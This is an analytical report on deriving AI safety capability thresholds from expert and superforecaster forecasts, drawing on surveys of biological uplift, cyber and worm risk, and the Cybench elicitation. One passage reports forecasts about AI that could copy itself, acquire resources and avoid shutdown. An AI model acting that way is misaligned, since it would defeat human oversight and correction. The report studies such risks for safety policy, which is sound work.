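The rule for T requires forecasts at several levels of one capability, which Parry, Williams and colleagues collected in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a trial in which novices attempted three basic laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's result and seeing one another's forecasts.

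The respondents also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. They estimated how different possible results would affect the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. "Human-caused" included laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The gap of about two years between the trial and the harm gives attackers time to use the model, as the rule requires.

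| AI-assisted novices who succeed | Median forecast risk in 2028 | Added risk (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1.3% | 1.0 |

The success rate with only the internet was also 5% in the hypothetical result of 25%, so a 5% rate with AI amounts to no uplift. The 0.3% forecast can therefore stand in for R<sub>0</sub>. Between the three points, the simplest approach is to draw straight lines. If the added risk is a<sub>1</sub> at success rate c<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> at the next rate, c<sub>2</sub>, then a tolerance t between a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> gives

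T = c<sub>1</sub> + (c<sub>2</sub> − c<sub>1</sub>) × (t − a<sub>1</sub>) / (a<sub>2</sub> − a<sub>1</sub>)

A tolerance of 0.1 points falls on the first line, a quarter of the way from 5% to 25%, so the threshold is 10% of novices succeeding. A tolerance of 0.5 points falls on the second line, so the threshold is 25 + 25 × (0.5 − 0.4) / (1.0 − 0.4), or about 29%. A tolerance of one point puts the threshold at 50%.

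These are the first thresholds in this report that come from real answers, and they depend heavily on the tolerance. The same respondents expected a median success rate of 7% with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if repeated in 2030. By their forecasts, a company with a tolerance of 0.1 points would reach its threshold by about 2030, while one with a tolerance of 0.5 points would still be far from its threshold.

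The thresholds also depend on how steep the curve is. The next table shows how they change if the true added risk is half or double the median forecast at every level.

| Tolerance (points) | Added risk half as large | Median forecast | Added risk twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 10% | about 8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | about 29% | about 18% |
| 1.0 | above 50% | 50% | about 29% |

With a tolerance of half a point, the threshold for triggering safeguards is a 29% success rate among novices. An error of a factor of two would move it to either 18% or 50%.

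### How much precision the forecasts support

A factor of two is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the estimates of the risk in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Suppose that a forecaster at each end of this range raised their estimate in the same proportions as the medians. The one at 0.005% would reach only about 0.02% if half the novices succeeded, and would never cross even the tolerance of 0.1 points. The one at 1% would cross the tolerance of 0.5 points when about 12% or 13% of novices succeeded. The median threshold of 29% therefore lies between the thresholds of people who would hardly ever restrict a model on these grounds and those of people who would do so at a fairly low success rate.

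The range of answers was much narrower in the second survey. The narrowing is encouraging if respondents had learned from the trial's result, but they had also seen one another's answers. They may have moved towards the middle of the group, which would narrow the range whether or not the group was right.

The straight lines also create false precision. No one in the survey estimated the risk at a success rate of 10%. If we assume only that risk never falls as the success rate rises, the threshold could be anywhere between 5% and 25% for a tolerance of 0.1 points, and anywhere between 25% and 50% for a tolerance of 0.5 points. Asking about more success rates would narrow these ranges with little extra effort, though respondents might then simply space their answers evenly.

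The starting risk, R<sub>0</sub>, is also uncertain enough to change a threshold. After the respondents learned the result of the real trial, their median forecast for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If R<sub>0</sub> were 0.2% and the rest of the curve stayed the same, the added risk would already be 0.1 percentage points at a success rate of 5%. The strictest of the three tolerances would then put the threshold at no uplift.

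Testing a model against the threshold adds another source of error. The hypothetical repeats were the same size as the original trial, which split 153 people between two groups. If eight of 77 AI-assisted novices succeeded, the rate would be about 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 5% to 19%. A 5% rate would mean only about four fewer successes. A company with a 10% threshold could test the same model twice and get one result above it and one below.

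The calculation therefore supports a range better than a single number. If the true risk could be half or twice the forecast, a tolerance of half a point gives a range of 18% to 50%. A developer that wanted to stay within its tolerance even if the risk were twice as high as forecast would use 18%. The range is still more informative than "significant" help or "meaningful" assistance, because it rules out waiting until most novices succeed. But it is too wide to settle a dispute between a company that prefers 25% and a regulator that prefers 35%.

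### Cyber risk models

Forecasters of cyber risk have more data to work with than forecasters of epidemics, because cyberattacks happen all the time and leave some record of their costs. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the six-step method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to build nine risk models, for attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state institutions. Murray, Quarks and several of the others worked at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success to get the expected yearly damage in dollars.

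The team represented AI capability by the hardest task that an AI model could complete on each of two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached estimated how the parts of one risk model, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, would change as AI became able to complete harder tasks. Each expert made 50 estimates, discussed the reasons for them in a workshop and then estimated again. Repeating this for all nine risk models would have been impractical, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different cybersecurity experts and produce the remaining estimates. One human expert then checked those estimates for implausible values.

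In seven of the nine models, AI at its late-2025 level raised the expected damage above the baseline. The expected damage was higher still if AI could do every task in the benchmarks. No single factor accounted for the increase across all the models, which is a reason to doubt thresholds based only on whether AI makes an individual attack more likely to succeed. AI that only lets criminals attack more targets can also greatly increase the damage.

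The exact figures are much less reliable than the direction of change. The team could compare human and simulated experts on the ransomware model, and there the humans forecast far larger increases, in places more than ten times larger. The two groups gave similar probabilities but very different estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers. If a regulator set a limit on expected damage, the choice between human and simulated experts could move the threshold across much of the scale.

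The simulated experts' curve was also uneven. They sometimes estimated less damage when AI became able to do a harder task, even though they were told it could still do all the easier ones. The expected damage could therefore rise above the limit, drop below it and rise above it again. Under the rule for T, the threshold would be set at the first crossing, which might be an artefact. The human experts' combined curve rose steadily, but one expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline in the question, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

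Even the finding that AI reduced the risk in two models is partly an artefact. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down, which may be true. But their ranges were also narrower than those in the baseline estimates, which removed some of the unlikely but very costly outcomes and so lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They compare their work with nuclear power, where numerical risk assessment also had to develop over time. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an article about the project, likens it to WASH-1400, the American reactor safety study of 1975, and predicts that the first estimates will be imperfect but good enough for people to start identifying their disagreements.

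### Computer worms

A later cyber study comes closer to the form the rule requires. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters about worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Between 17 and 21 people answered each round. Respondents assumed that AI had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the most powerful kind of software exploit in three months, and that anyone could download the AI model without safeguards.

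The median expert put the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% on this supposition, 3.5 times the estimate without it. The median superforecaster said 15%, three times the estimate without it. The added risk is therefore about 29 percentage points for the experts and ten for the superforecasters. These estimates differ by almost a factor of three, but both put the capability past the threshold for someone who would tolerate, for example, two points of added risk. An imprecise forecast can be enough to show that a particular capability is too risky without safeguards, even if it cannot show how much less capability would be acceptable. Respondents gave no forecasts for 5% or 10% of hackers, so the threshold could lie anywhere below 25%.

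The answer is less clear if the limit is on expected damage. The survey's median forecasts rose from $15 billion to $67 billion a year for experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion for superforecasters. The risk model that Halstead and Righetti built from estimates of attackers' abilities and willingness gave an increase of only about $1 billion to $10 billion. That model covers only the year's first major attack, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to cause most of the damage. They find the survey's baseline implausible, since past major worms caused only about $1 billion of damage a year on average, and they give more weight to their other methods. If the limit were $15 billion in added damage, the capability would cross the threshold according to the survey but not the risk model.

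The forecasts also go out of date quickly. Halstead and Righetti expect AI that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws to help attackers most in the first few weeks or months, before people install the fixes. Later, software companies could use the same AI to remove flaws before release. The added risk from a capability might be large in its first year and much smaller in its third, so a threshold based on the first year could eventually be too strict.

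### From separate forecasts to a common threshold

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt so far to turn such estimates into thresholds for a whole industry. They propose minimum thresholds that every frontier developer would share and outsiders could check. For each type of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. Another factor adjusts for how people can access the model. It is 1 for a model on public sale, lower for one restricted to trusted customers, and possibly higher for one that anyone can download and modify.

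This method would let a regulator apply one limit on expected harm to models with very different release plans. But for cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues had to use their own illustrative values for attack volumes, success rates and release factors, which they would like to replace with structured expert estimates and audited data. Their baseline for global cyber damage is also uncertain, at $500 billion a year with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. An increase of $50 billion, about the median expert forecast in the worm survey, would be difficult to detect against a total that uncertain.

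For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any common minimum. Righetti, by contrast, published a central estimate and recommended targeted safeguards if AI reached the capability in question. They differ partly because the estimates would be used for different purposes. A company deciding whether to prepare safeguards can reasonably act on a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten, because waiting could do serious harm. An auditor needs much stronger evidence to tell one company that it has crossed a threshold and another that it has not.

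### What companies have done with forecasts

No frontier developer appears to have published a capability threshold calculated from a conditional forecast of harm. Anterola and colleagues call existing thresholds ad hoc and say companies give limited justification for them. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold comes closest in its wording because it refers to additional expected harm, but it gives no figure. OpenAI's High cyber threshold concerns similar attacks but depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

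Companies do some of the work that a forecast would need. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, several firms have made cyber threat modelling part of their risk management, and it can help them choose tests and safeguards. A threat model lists routes to harm, so it could provide the structure for a risk model, but it does not show how probable each route is.

Forecasts may already have more influence than the published policies suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute says it has informed frontier companies' decisions about these policies, but most of the details are confidential. Outsiders cannot tell whether a forecast moved a threshold, supported a choice the company had already made, or affected only its safeguards. They also cannot see what question the forecasters answered or what tolerance the company applied to the result. A forecast used this way might improve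 a company's decision, but it cannot justify the threshold to outsiders.

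## How the wording of the question changes the forecast

In all these forecasts, the wording of the question determines what forecasters assume and how they express their answers. Either can greatly change where a threshold is placed.

### What forecasters infer from the condition

Suppose researchers ask a panel how likely a biological attack is in 2029 if a model passes a difficult virology test by the end of 2027. The panellists will consider how the model could help an attacker, and they will also infer that AI progress has been fast, that other companies probably have similar models, and that the models of 2029 will be even better. Their answers will reflect all of this, but a company setting a threshold needs to know how much releasing the model would change the risk.

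The two can differ a lot. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might think fast and slow progress are equally likely and expect the company to release the model if it passes.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model passes the test | 80% | 20% |
| Yearly risk of an attack without the model | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Yearly risk with the model on sale | 1.2% | 0.4% |

The model adds 0.2 percentage points of risk at either speed. But if it passes, the forecaster's probability of fast progress rises from 50% to 80%, and if it fails, that probability falls to 20%. The conditional forecasts are therefore

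P(H | pass) = 0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 0.4% = 1.04%

P(H | fail) = 0.2 × 1.0% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.36%

The model accounts for 0.2 points of the 0.68-point difference. The other 0.48 points come from what the forecaster has learned about the speed of progress. A company that tolerates a half-point increase would conclude that the model was past the threshold, even though withholding it would reduce the risk by only 0.2 points.

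Statisticians write P(H | C) for the probability of harm once we learn that C is true. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(H | do(C)) for the probability of harm if someone brings C about. The rule for placing a threshold depends on the second probability, which Abaluck also considers more relevant to decisions, but survey researchers usually ask for the first.

Conditional forecasts are very useful for finding out what evidence would change people's minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and turned their answers into 75 questions about possible future events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each event would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One of the most informative questions was about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI.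 High revenue is presumably a sign of how advanced and widespread AI has become, so reducing it by making the software cheaper would not be expected to prevent extinction.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, contains an even clearer case. It describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For both groups, one of the most informative future events was their own peers changing their minds about the risk. Such a change is good evidence of danger but does almost nothing to cause it.

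The sceptics' answers about dangerous capabilities have the same ambiguity. They saw a chance of about 1% that independent evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 from 0.1% to 1%, as Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments about AI risk but would have taken such a finding as confirming them. Part of the tenfold rise therefore reflects a change of mind about the arguments, and that part would remain even if the developer locked the model away.

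A date in the condition makes the problem worse. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers at AI research tasks by 2027. Someone who had expected AI to reach that level in 2040 would have to imagine that progress was already far ahead of their expectations. That is a good reason to forecast further acceleration, regardless of how much AI systems contribute to it by doing research.

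Researchers can remove much of the problem by including the same news in both halves of the comparison. They can ask forecasters to suppose that the model has passed the test, then compare the risk if the company sells it with the risk if the company never does. In the invented example, the answers would be 1.04% and 0.8 × 1.0% + 0.2 × 0.2% = 0.84%, and the difference is the correct 0.2 percentage points. Forecasters might still infer something from a decision to withhold the model, such as that a government had intervened. To prevent this, the question could state that the company decides by tossing a coin.

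The Forecasting Research Institute's biology survey did something else. It compared each conditional forecast with the respondents' overall forecast, P(H), which already allows for the chance that the capability arrives. The two comparisons are related by

P(H | C) − P(H) = (1 − P(C)) × [P(H | C) − P(H | not C)]

In the invented example, P(C) is 50%, so comparing the conditional forecast with the overall forecast halves the difference, to 0.34 points. An expert who was almost certain that AI would reach the level in question would give nearly the same answer to both questions, and so would seem to think the capability harmless even if they considered it very dangerous. The medians alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in that survey overstates or understates the capability's effect. It could overstate the effect because it includes news about AI progress,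 or understate it because the 0.3% already includes some of the danger.

### Access, safeguards and rivals

If a question doesn't say who can use the model, respondents will make their own guesses. Abaluck would require every question to specify the condition, the harm and its severity, the deadline, the places or people it covers, and the model's causal role. In one example, OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 through a generally available interface before June 2028, without enhanced biological safeguards such as identity checks on customers with high-risk queries. The harm is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 2029. The incident counts only if access to GPT-7 was necessary for it or contributed substantially to it.

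The last clause cleverly makes causation part of the outcome. An attack with a rival's model would not count, so forecasters don't need to subtract it. But "necessary" and "substantial" can give different results. If an attacker used GPT-7 but could have got the same help elsewhere, GPT-7 was a substantial factor but not a necessary one. The clause also leaves out any attacks that GPT-7 helped to prevent, so the forecast covers the harm the model contributes to, not its net effect. Forecasters could also still infer from the condition that the company was careless and that the law allowed this.

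A forecast of how much risk a model adds can depend more on which rival models are assumed to be on sale than on the model being assessed. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.40% with no such model on sale, 0.60% with one and 0.65% with four. The first release adds 0.20 percentage points, but the fourth adds less than 0.05, even if all four models are identical. A regulator setting a threshold that binds every developer should ask about all four together, because its rule could keep all of them off the market.

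A question that doesn't specify safeguards creates a circular problem. Forecasters may give a low forecast because they expect a company to strengthen its safeguards once a model becomes dangerous. If the company takes the low forecast as evidence that it can delay those safeguards, it removes the reason the forecast was low. A question meant to set the threshold should therefore be conditional on the company adding no further safeguards. Whether planned safeguards are sufficient is a separate question, and the answers to the two can differ widely, as they did in the institute's biology survey.

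### Years, percentages and odds

People may answer two questions differently even when the questions mean the same thing. The research group AI Impacts has tested this in its surveys of AI researchers. It asked some for the probability that AI will reach a milestone within a given number of years (*fixed years*) and others for the number of years until that probability reaches a given level (*fixed probabilities*). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, noted that the two formats are logically equivalent but found that the choice of format affected the answers to every prediction question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reported a 2019 survey, found that timelines were 57% shorter with fixed probabilities.

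The effect was as large in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 34 years when the question fixed the years, and within 17 years when it fixed the probabilities. Grace and colleagues weighted the two formats equally because they did not know which was more accurate.

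A survey about thresholds can also fix either the capability or the risk and ask for the other. The surveys on biological attacks and computer worms fixed the capability and asked experts to estimate the risk. They could instead have asked what success rate among novices would add, say, half a point of risk. The answer would be a threshold, but the AI Impacts results give little reason to expect it to match the one implied by the original questions.

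In the 2023 survey, some researchers were asked when machines would outperform humans in every occupation, and others were asked about every task. The date for a 50% chance was 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks. The 69-year gap is surprising because an occupation seems to be little more than a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest that the gap may not be purely an effect of wording. Only the question about tasks included an assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and respondents considered several specific jobs before answering the question about all occupations. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Anthropic's threshold for models that can substitute for scarce weapons experts, because forecasters may imagine something much more advanced when asked about replacing an expert than when asked about passing tests of an expert's tasks.

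Asking for odds instead of percentages had a far larger effect in one survey about very small risks. Alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. The institute later gave people from the same sample ten example probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out is lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

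The follow-up asked for odds instead of percentages, and it also gave examples, including a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The median answer was close to that figure. The percentage format may also have pulled answers up, since people rarely use percentages with several zeros after the decimal point. The follow-up therefore shows that these people had no stable estimate of the risk, but we can't tell from it whether the odds format or the examples changed their answers more.

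Studies of risk communication offer a partial explanation. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than a chance that "1 in 20 people" will be affected. If so, someone with a fixed sense of how dangerous something is would give a higher probability when expressing it as a percentage than as a frequency. This is consistent with the direction of the result but hardly accounts for its size.

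Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to format. An institute employee, replying to a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected a smaller one among tournament participants, because the experts mostly had considered views already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The tournament's results give this some indirect support. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so they can use very small percentages when there is a historical record. AI-assisted attacks have no such record. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

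Most of the forecasts that would set a biological threshold are below 2%, and they often differ by a few tenths of a percentage point. If the wording of the question changed them by a factor of 750,000, they would be meaningless, and even a factor of three would move most of the thresholds calculated from them. Researchers could at least show respondents each answer as both a percentage and a frequency, such as 0.3% and 3 in 1,000, and let them correct whichever looks wrong.

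Forecasts can also change meaning when the answers are reported in different words from the question. In its later panel survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid AI progress) was to be the best match for reality. It first reported the answers as the probability that each scenario would happen, including a 28% chance of the slow scenario. But a scenario can be the best match of the three and still be wrong in most of its details. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error.

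### One judgement or a chain of steps

Researchers can ask for the total risk in one question, or ask for the probability of each step on the path to harm and multiply the answers. Individual steps are easier to think about, but small errors compound. If forecasters overestimate the probability of each of five steps by a fifth, the product is about 2.5 times the true value.

The question about each step also has to specify that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and have a 40% chance of success at each of two steps, while the other half never succeed at either. The average chance is 20% at each step, and multiplying these averages gives 4%. The true chance of completing both steps is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8%, because the groups that get past the first step are all skilled. An expert who reads the second question as "given that the group has already completed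 the first step" will answer 40%, and multiplying that by the 20% for the first step gives the correct 8%.

Other connections are harder to capture in separate questions. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. An expert who estimates total damage can allow for both, at least roughly. If panellists agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. An analyst who multiplies their estimates for each step replaces their differing views on this with a single assumption.

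The two methods can give quite different results, as they did for the expected damage from computer worms. Asking the same people for both the steps and the total would show whether they accept the product of their estimates for the steps. If they don't, they need to revise either the steps or the total, or the model is missing something.

### The Cybench pilot

A small study of cyberattacks had several of these problems. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried to translate performance on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, into a probability of harm. In their scenario, a criminal group uses targeted phishing to break into a large American company. They asked experts how likely the group was to succeed at one step, making and deploying its malware, assuming it had completed the earlier ones.

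The experts considered five puzzles in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The researchers told them that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle to read about it, write down an estimate, discuss it and revise.

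Seven of the 20 invited experts answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded two of the seven for misunderstanding what was asked. The published estimates are 30–35% with the AI models of late 2024 and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

The individual answers behind the 40–65% range fall into two camps, which the range alone doesn't show. For the hardest puzzle, the three remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in the other group both gave 38%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. The second group thought that the puzzles were too tidy to be strong evidence about real malware development, and that few criminals would know how to use the model well.

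Discussion seems to have brought the experts within each group closer to agreement. One expert in the first group raised their estimate for the fourth puzzle from 40% to 55% after seeing colleagues' estimates of 55% and 60%. An expert in the second group wrote that the discussion had given them reason to think more about whether the puzzle resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. By the end, the groups were answering different questions, the first about the model's skill and the second about the puzzle's realism.

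The experts also wanted to know how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and how well they could use AI. It was unclear whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once, and whether it needed several attempts. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts were making different assumptions about these details, so some of the apparent disagreement about risk may have been about what the question meant.

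Supplying the 25% baseline gave every expert the same starting point, but it probably also anchored their answers. Two experts gave a final answer of 25.5% for the easiest puzzle, which looks like a small adjustment to the baseline. No estimate was below 25%, and some experts said the rising difficulty of the puzzles had inclined them to raise their answer each time. A different baseline could also change the threshold. The average final answer for the hardest puzzle is 58%, which is 33 points above the baseline and about 2.3 times as high, and the experts did not say whether they meant an absolute or a relative increase. If the true baseline were 10%, adding 33 points would give 43%, while multiplying by 2.3 would give 23%.

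The difference between the groups is large enough to change where a threshold is placed. In a risk model that multiplies its steps, raising this step from 25% to 38% increases the expected damage by about half, if nothing else changes. Raising it to 72%, the first group's average, almost triples the expected damage. If a regulator would tolerate a doubling, the ability to solve the hardest puzzle is past the threshold under the first group's forecast but not the second's.

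These estimates also assume that the criminals have access to the model. If safeguards kept four in five groups from using it, the average chance of success would be 0.2 × 58% + 0.8 × 25%, or about 32%, and the model would add about 7 percentage points instead of 33. The pilot's figures therefore apply better to a model that anyone can download than to one with effective safeguards.

### Combining the answers

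Comparing a panel's answers with a tolerance requires combining them into one number. For the hardest Cybench puzzle, the mean of the five answers is 58%, although nobody gave an answer close to that. The median is 70%, which is above the published range. If a sixth panelist, from the second group, had answered 38%, the median would have fallen to 54%.

The gap was much wider in the adversarial collaboration. By the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant at 20%. For simplicity, the next table uses each group's median as the answer of everyone in that group. The geometric mean, which multiplies *n* answers together and takes the *n*th root, gives more weight to very low answers than the ordinary mean does.

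| Panel | Median | Mean | Geometric mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sceptics, 10 concerned | 0.12% | 9.2% | 1.2% | 20% |
| 11 sceptics, 11 concerned | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 10 sceptics, 12 concerned | 20% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 20% |

Replacing two of the 22 panellists can multiply the median forecast by more than 150. When a panel splits into camps, the median depends mostly on which camp the organisers recruited more of.

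The mean is easier to defend if the tolerance limits the probability of harm. A decision-maker who thinks each panellist equally likely to be right should use the average of their probabilities, just as the invented forecaster averaged over fast and slow progress. But one careless answer can dominate the mean. According to *Measuring subjective probabilities* (2018), people answering open-ended questions about probability often seem to choose 50% too readily, perhaps to mean that they don't know. In a panel of 20, one such answer would barely change the median but would add 2.5 points to the mean, more than most of the added risks in the biological surveys.

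A cautious regulator might prefer the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of panellists exceed. That protects the public if the most worried experts are right, but it also builds caution into the forecast. The tolerance is supposed to reflect how cautious to be, so combining a strict tolerance with a high percentile counts the same caution twice.

Subtracting one median forecast from another can also misstate how much risk a typical panellist thinks a model adds. Suppose three panellists put the risk without a model at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1.0%, and the risk with it at 0.9%, 0.4% and 1.1%. The median rises from 0.3% to 0.9%, an increase of 0.6 percentage points, yet two of the three think the model adds only 0.1 points. Added risks calculated by subtracting published medians, such as the 1.2 points for AI that matches the best virology team, could be misleading in the same way. Researchers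 can avoid this by calculating each person's difference first and then taking the median.

Averaging ratios is no safer. In one diagram, McCaslin and colleagues multiplied the experts' average probability of extinction, 17%, by the average factor by which an event changed it, because the experts had answered different sets of questions. This method could be far off when experts disagree widely. Suppose an event changes one expert's forecast from 0.1% to 1% and another's from 20% to 22%. Their average conditional forecast is 11.5%, but multiplying the average factor, 5.55, by the average starting forecast, about 10%, gives 56%.

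A single figure also doesn't show what the camps disagree about. The participants in the adversarial collaboration had eight weeks to persuade one another, and the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' barely moved. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the earlier tournament also had little effect. A lack of time or effort therefore probably doesn't explain the gap.

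Much of the disagreement was about timing. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the next thousand years and counted a wider range of disasters, the two groups' medians were 30% and 40%. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the concerned group in about 2045. Changing the deadline and the definition of harm removed most of a gap that eight weeks of argument had barely narrowed. Setting capability thresholds requires forecasts for the next few years, when disagreement about timing matters most.

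### Asking in several ways

Researchers can measure the effects of wording by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question, as AI Impacts does, and comparing the answers. They can then calculate a threshold from each version and publish the range.

The range of forecasts across wordings will sometimes not matter. In the worm study, a different wording would have to cut even the superforecasters' estimate of the added risk to a fifth to bring it down to two points. If every version of a question puts a capability on the same side of the tolerance, a critic cannot dismiss the result as a product of the wording.

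But the range covers only the versions that researchers tried, and the true value may lie outside it. Testing several versions also requires far more people than these surveys have had. If researchers had split the Cybench experts between two versions of the question, one version would have had at most three of the five remaining answers for the hardest puzzle. Members of the public and AI researchers are easier to recruit in large numbers, but the question's format may affect virologists' answers more or less than it affects theirs.

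Researchers can't correct a question that asks about the wrong thing by changing its format. Whether they ask for P(H | C) in percentages, in odds or as a chain of steps, the answers will include what forecasters infer about the speed of AI progress. To measure how much this inference affects the forecasts, researchers can randomly give some respondents the ordinary conditional question and others the version in which a coin toss decides whether the company releases the model.

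## How accurate such forecasts have been

Researchers usually check forecasters by waiting for the outcome and then scoring the probabilities they gave. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event happened, someone who gave it 80% scores 0.04 and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64, so lower scores are better. With enough questions, researchers can also check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

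### Why the forecasts that matter have no score

This method hardly works for large epidemics because they are so rare. If one panel puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, ten years without an epidemic would be only 1.13 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. It would take nearly 250 years without an epidemic to favour the first panel by 20 to 1, and AI will change in that time. A single epidemic would favour the second panel by five to one, but it would come too late to help set the threshold.

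Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. A forecast of the risk with a given capability can be checked only if a model reaches that capability by the stated date, and a forecast of the risk without it only if no model does. The threshold depends on the difference between the two risks, which nobody can observe. Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to judge. If a company adds safeguards in response to a worrying forecast and no attack follows, it is hard to tell whether the forecast was too high or the safeguards worked.

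Researchers can, however, score forecasts of earlier steps toward harm, such as when a model will pass a test or how much it will help people in a laboratory.

### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on laboratory forecasts comes from a trial run by Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. Parry and colleagues based their risk curve on hypothetical repeats of this trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, took part in summer 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group's models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

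The participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with a four-hour session each weekday. They received safety training, a short course on using AI and a goal for each task, but no protocols or human help. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

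Three of the five tasks were the core of a procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a relatively safe virus. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
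| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

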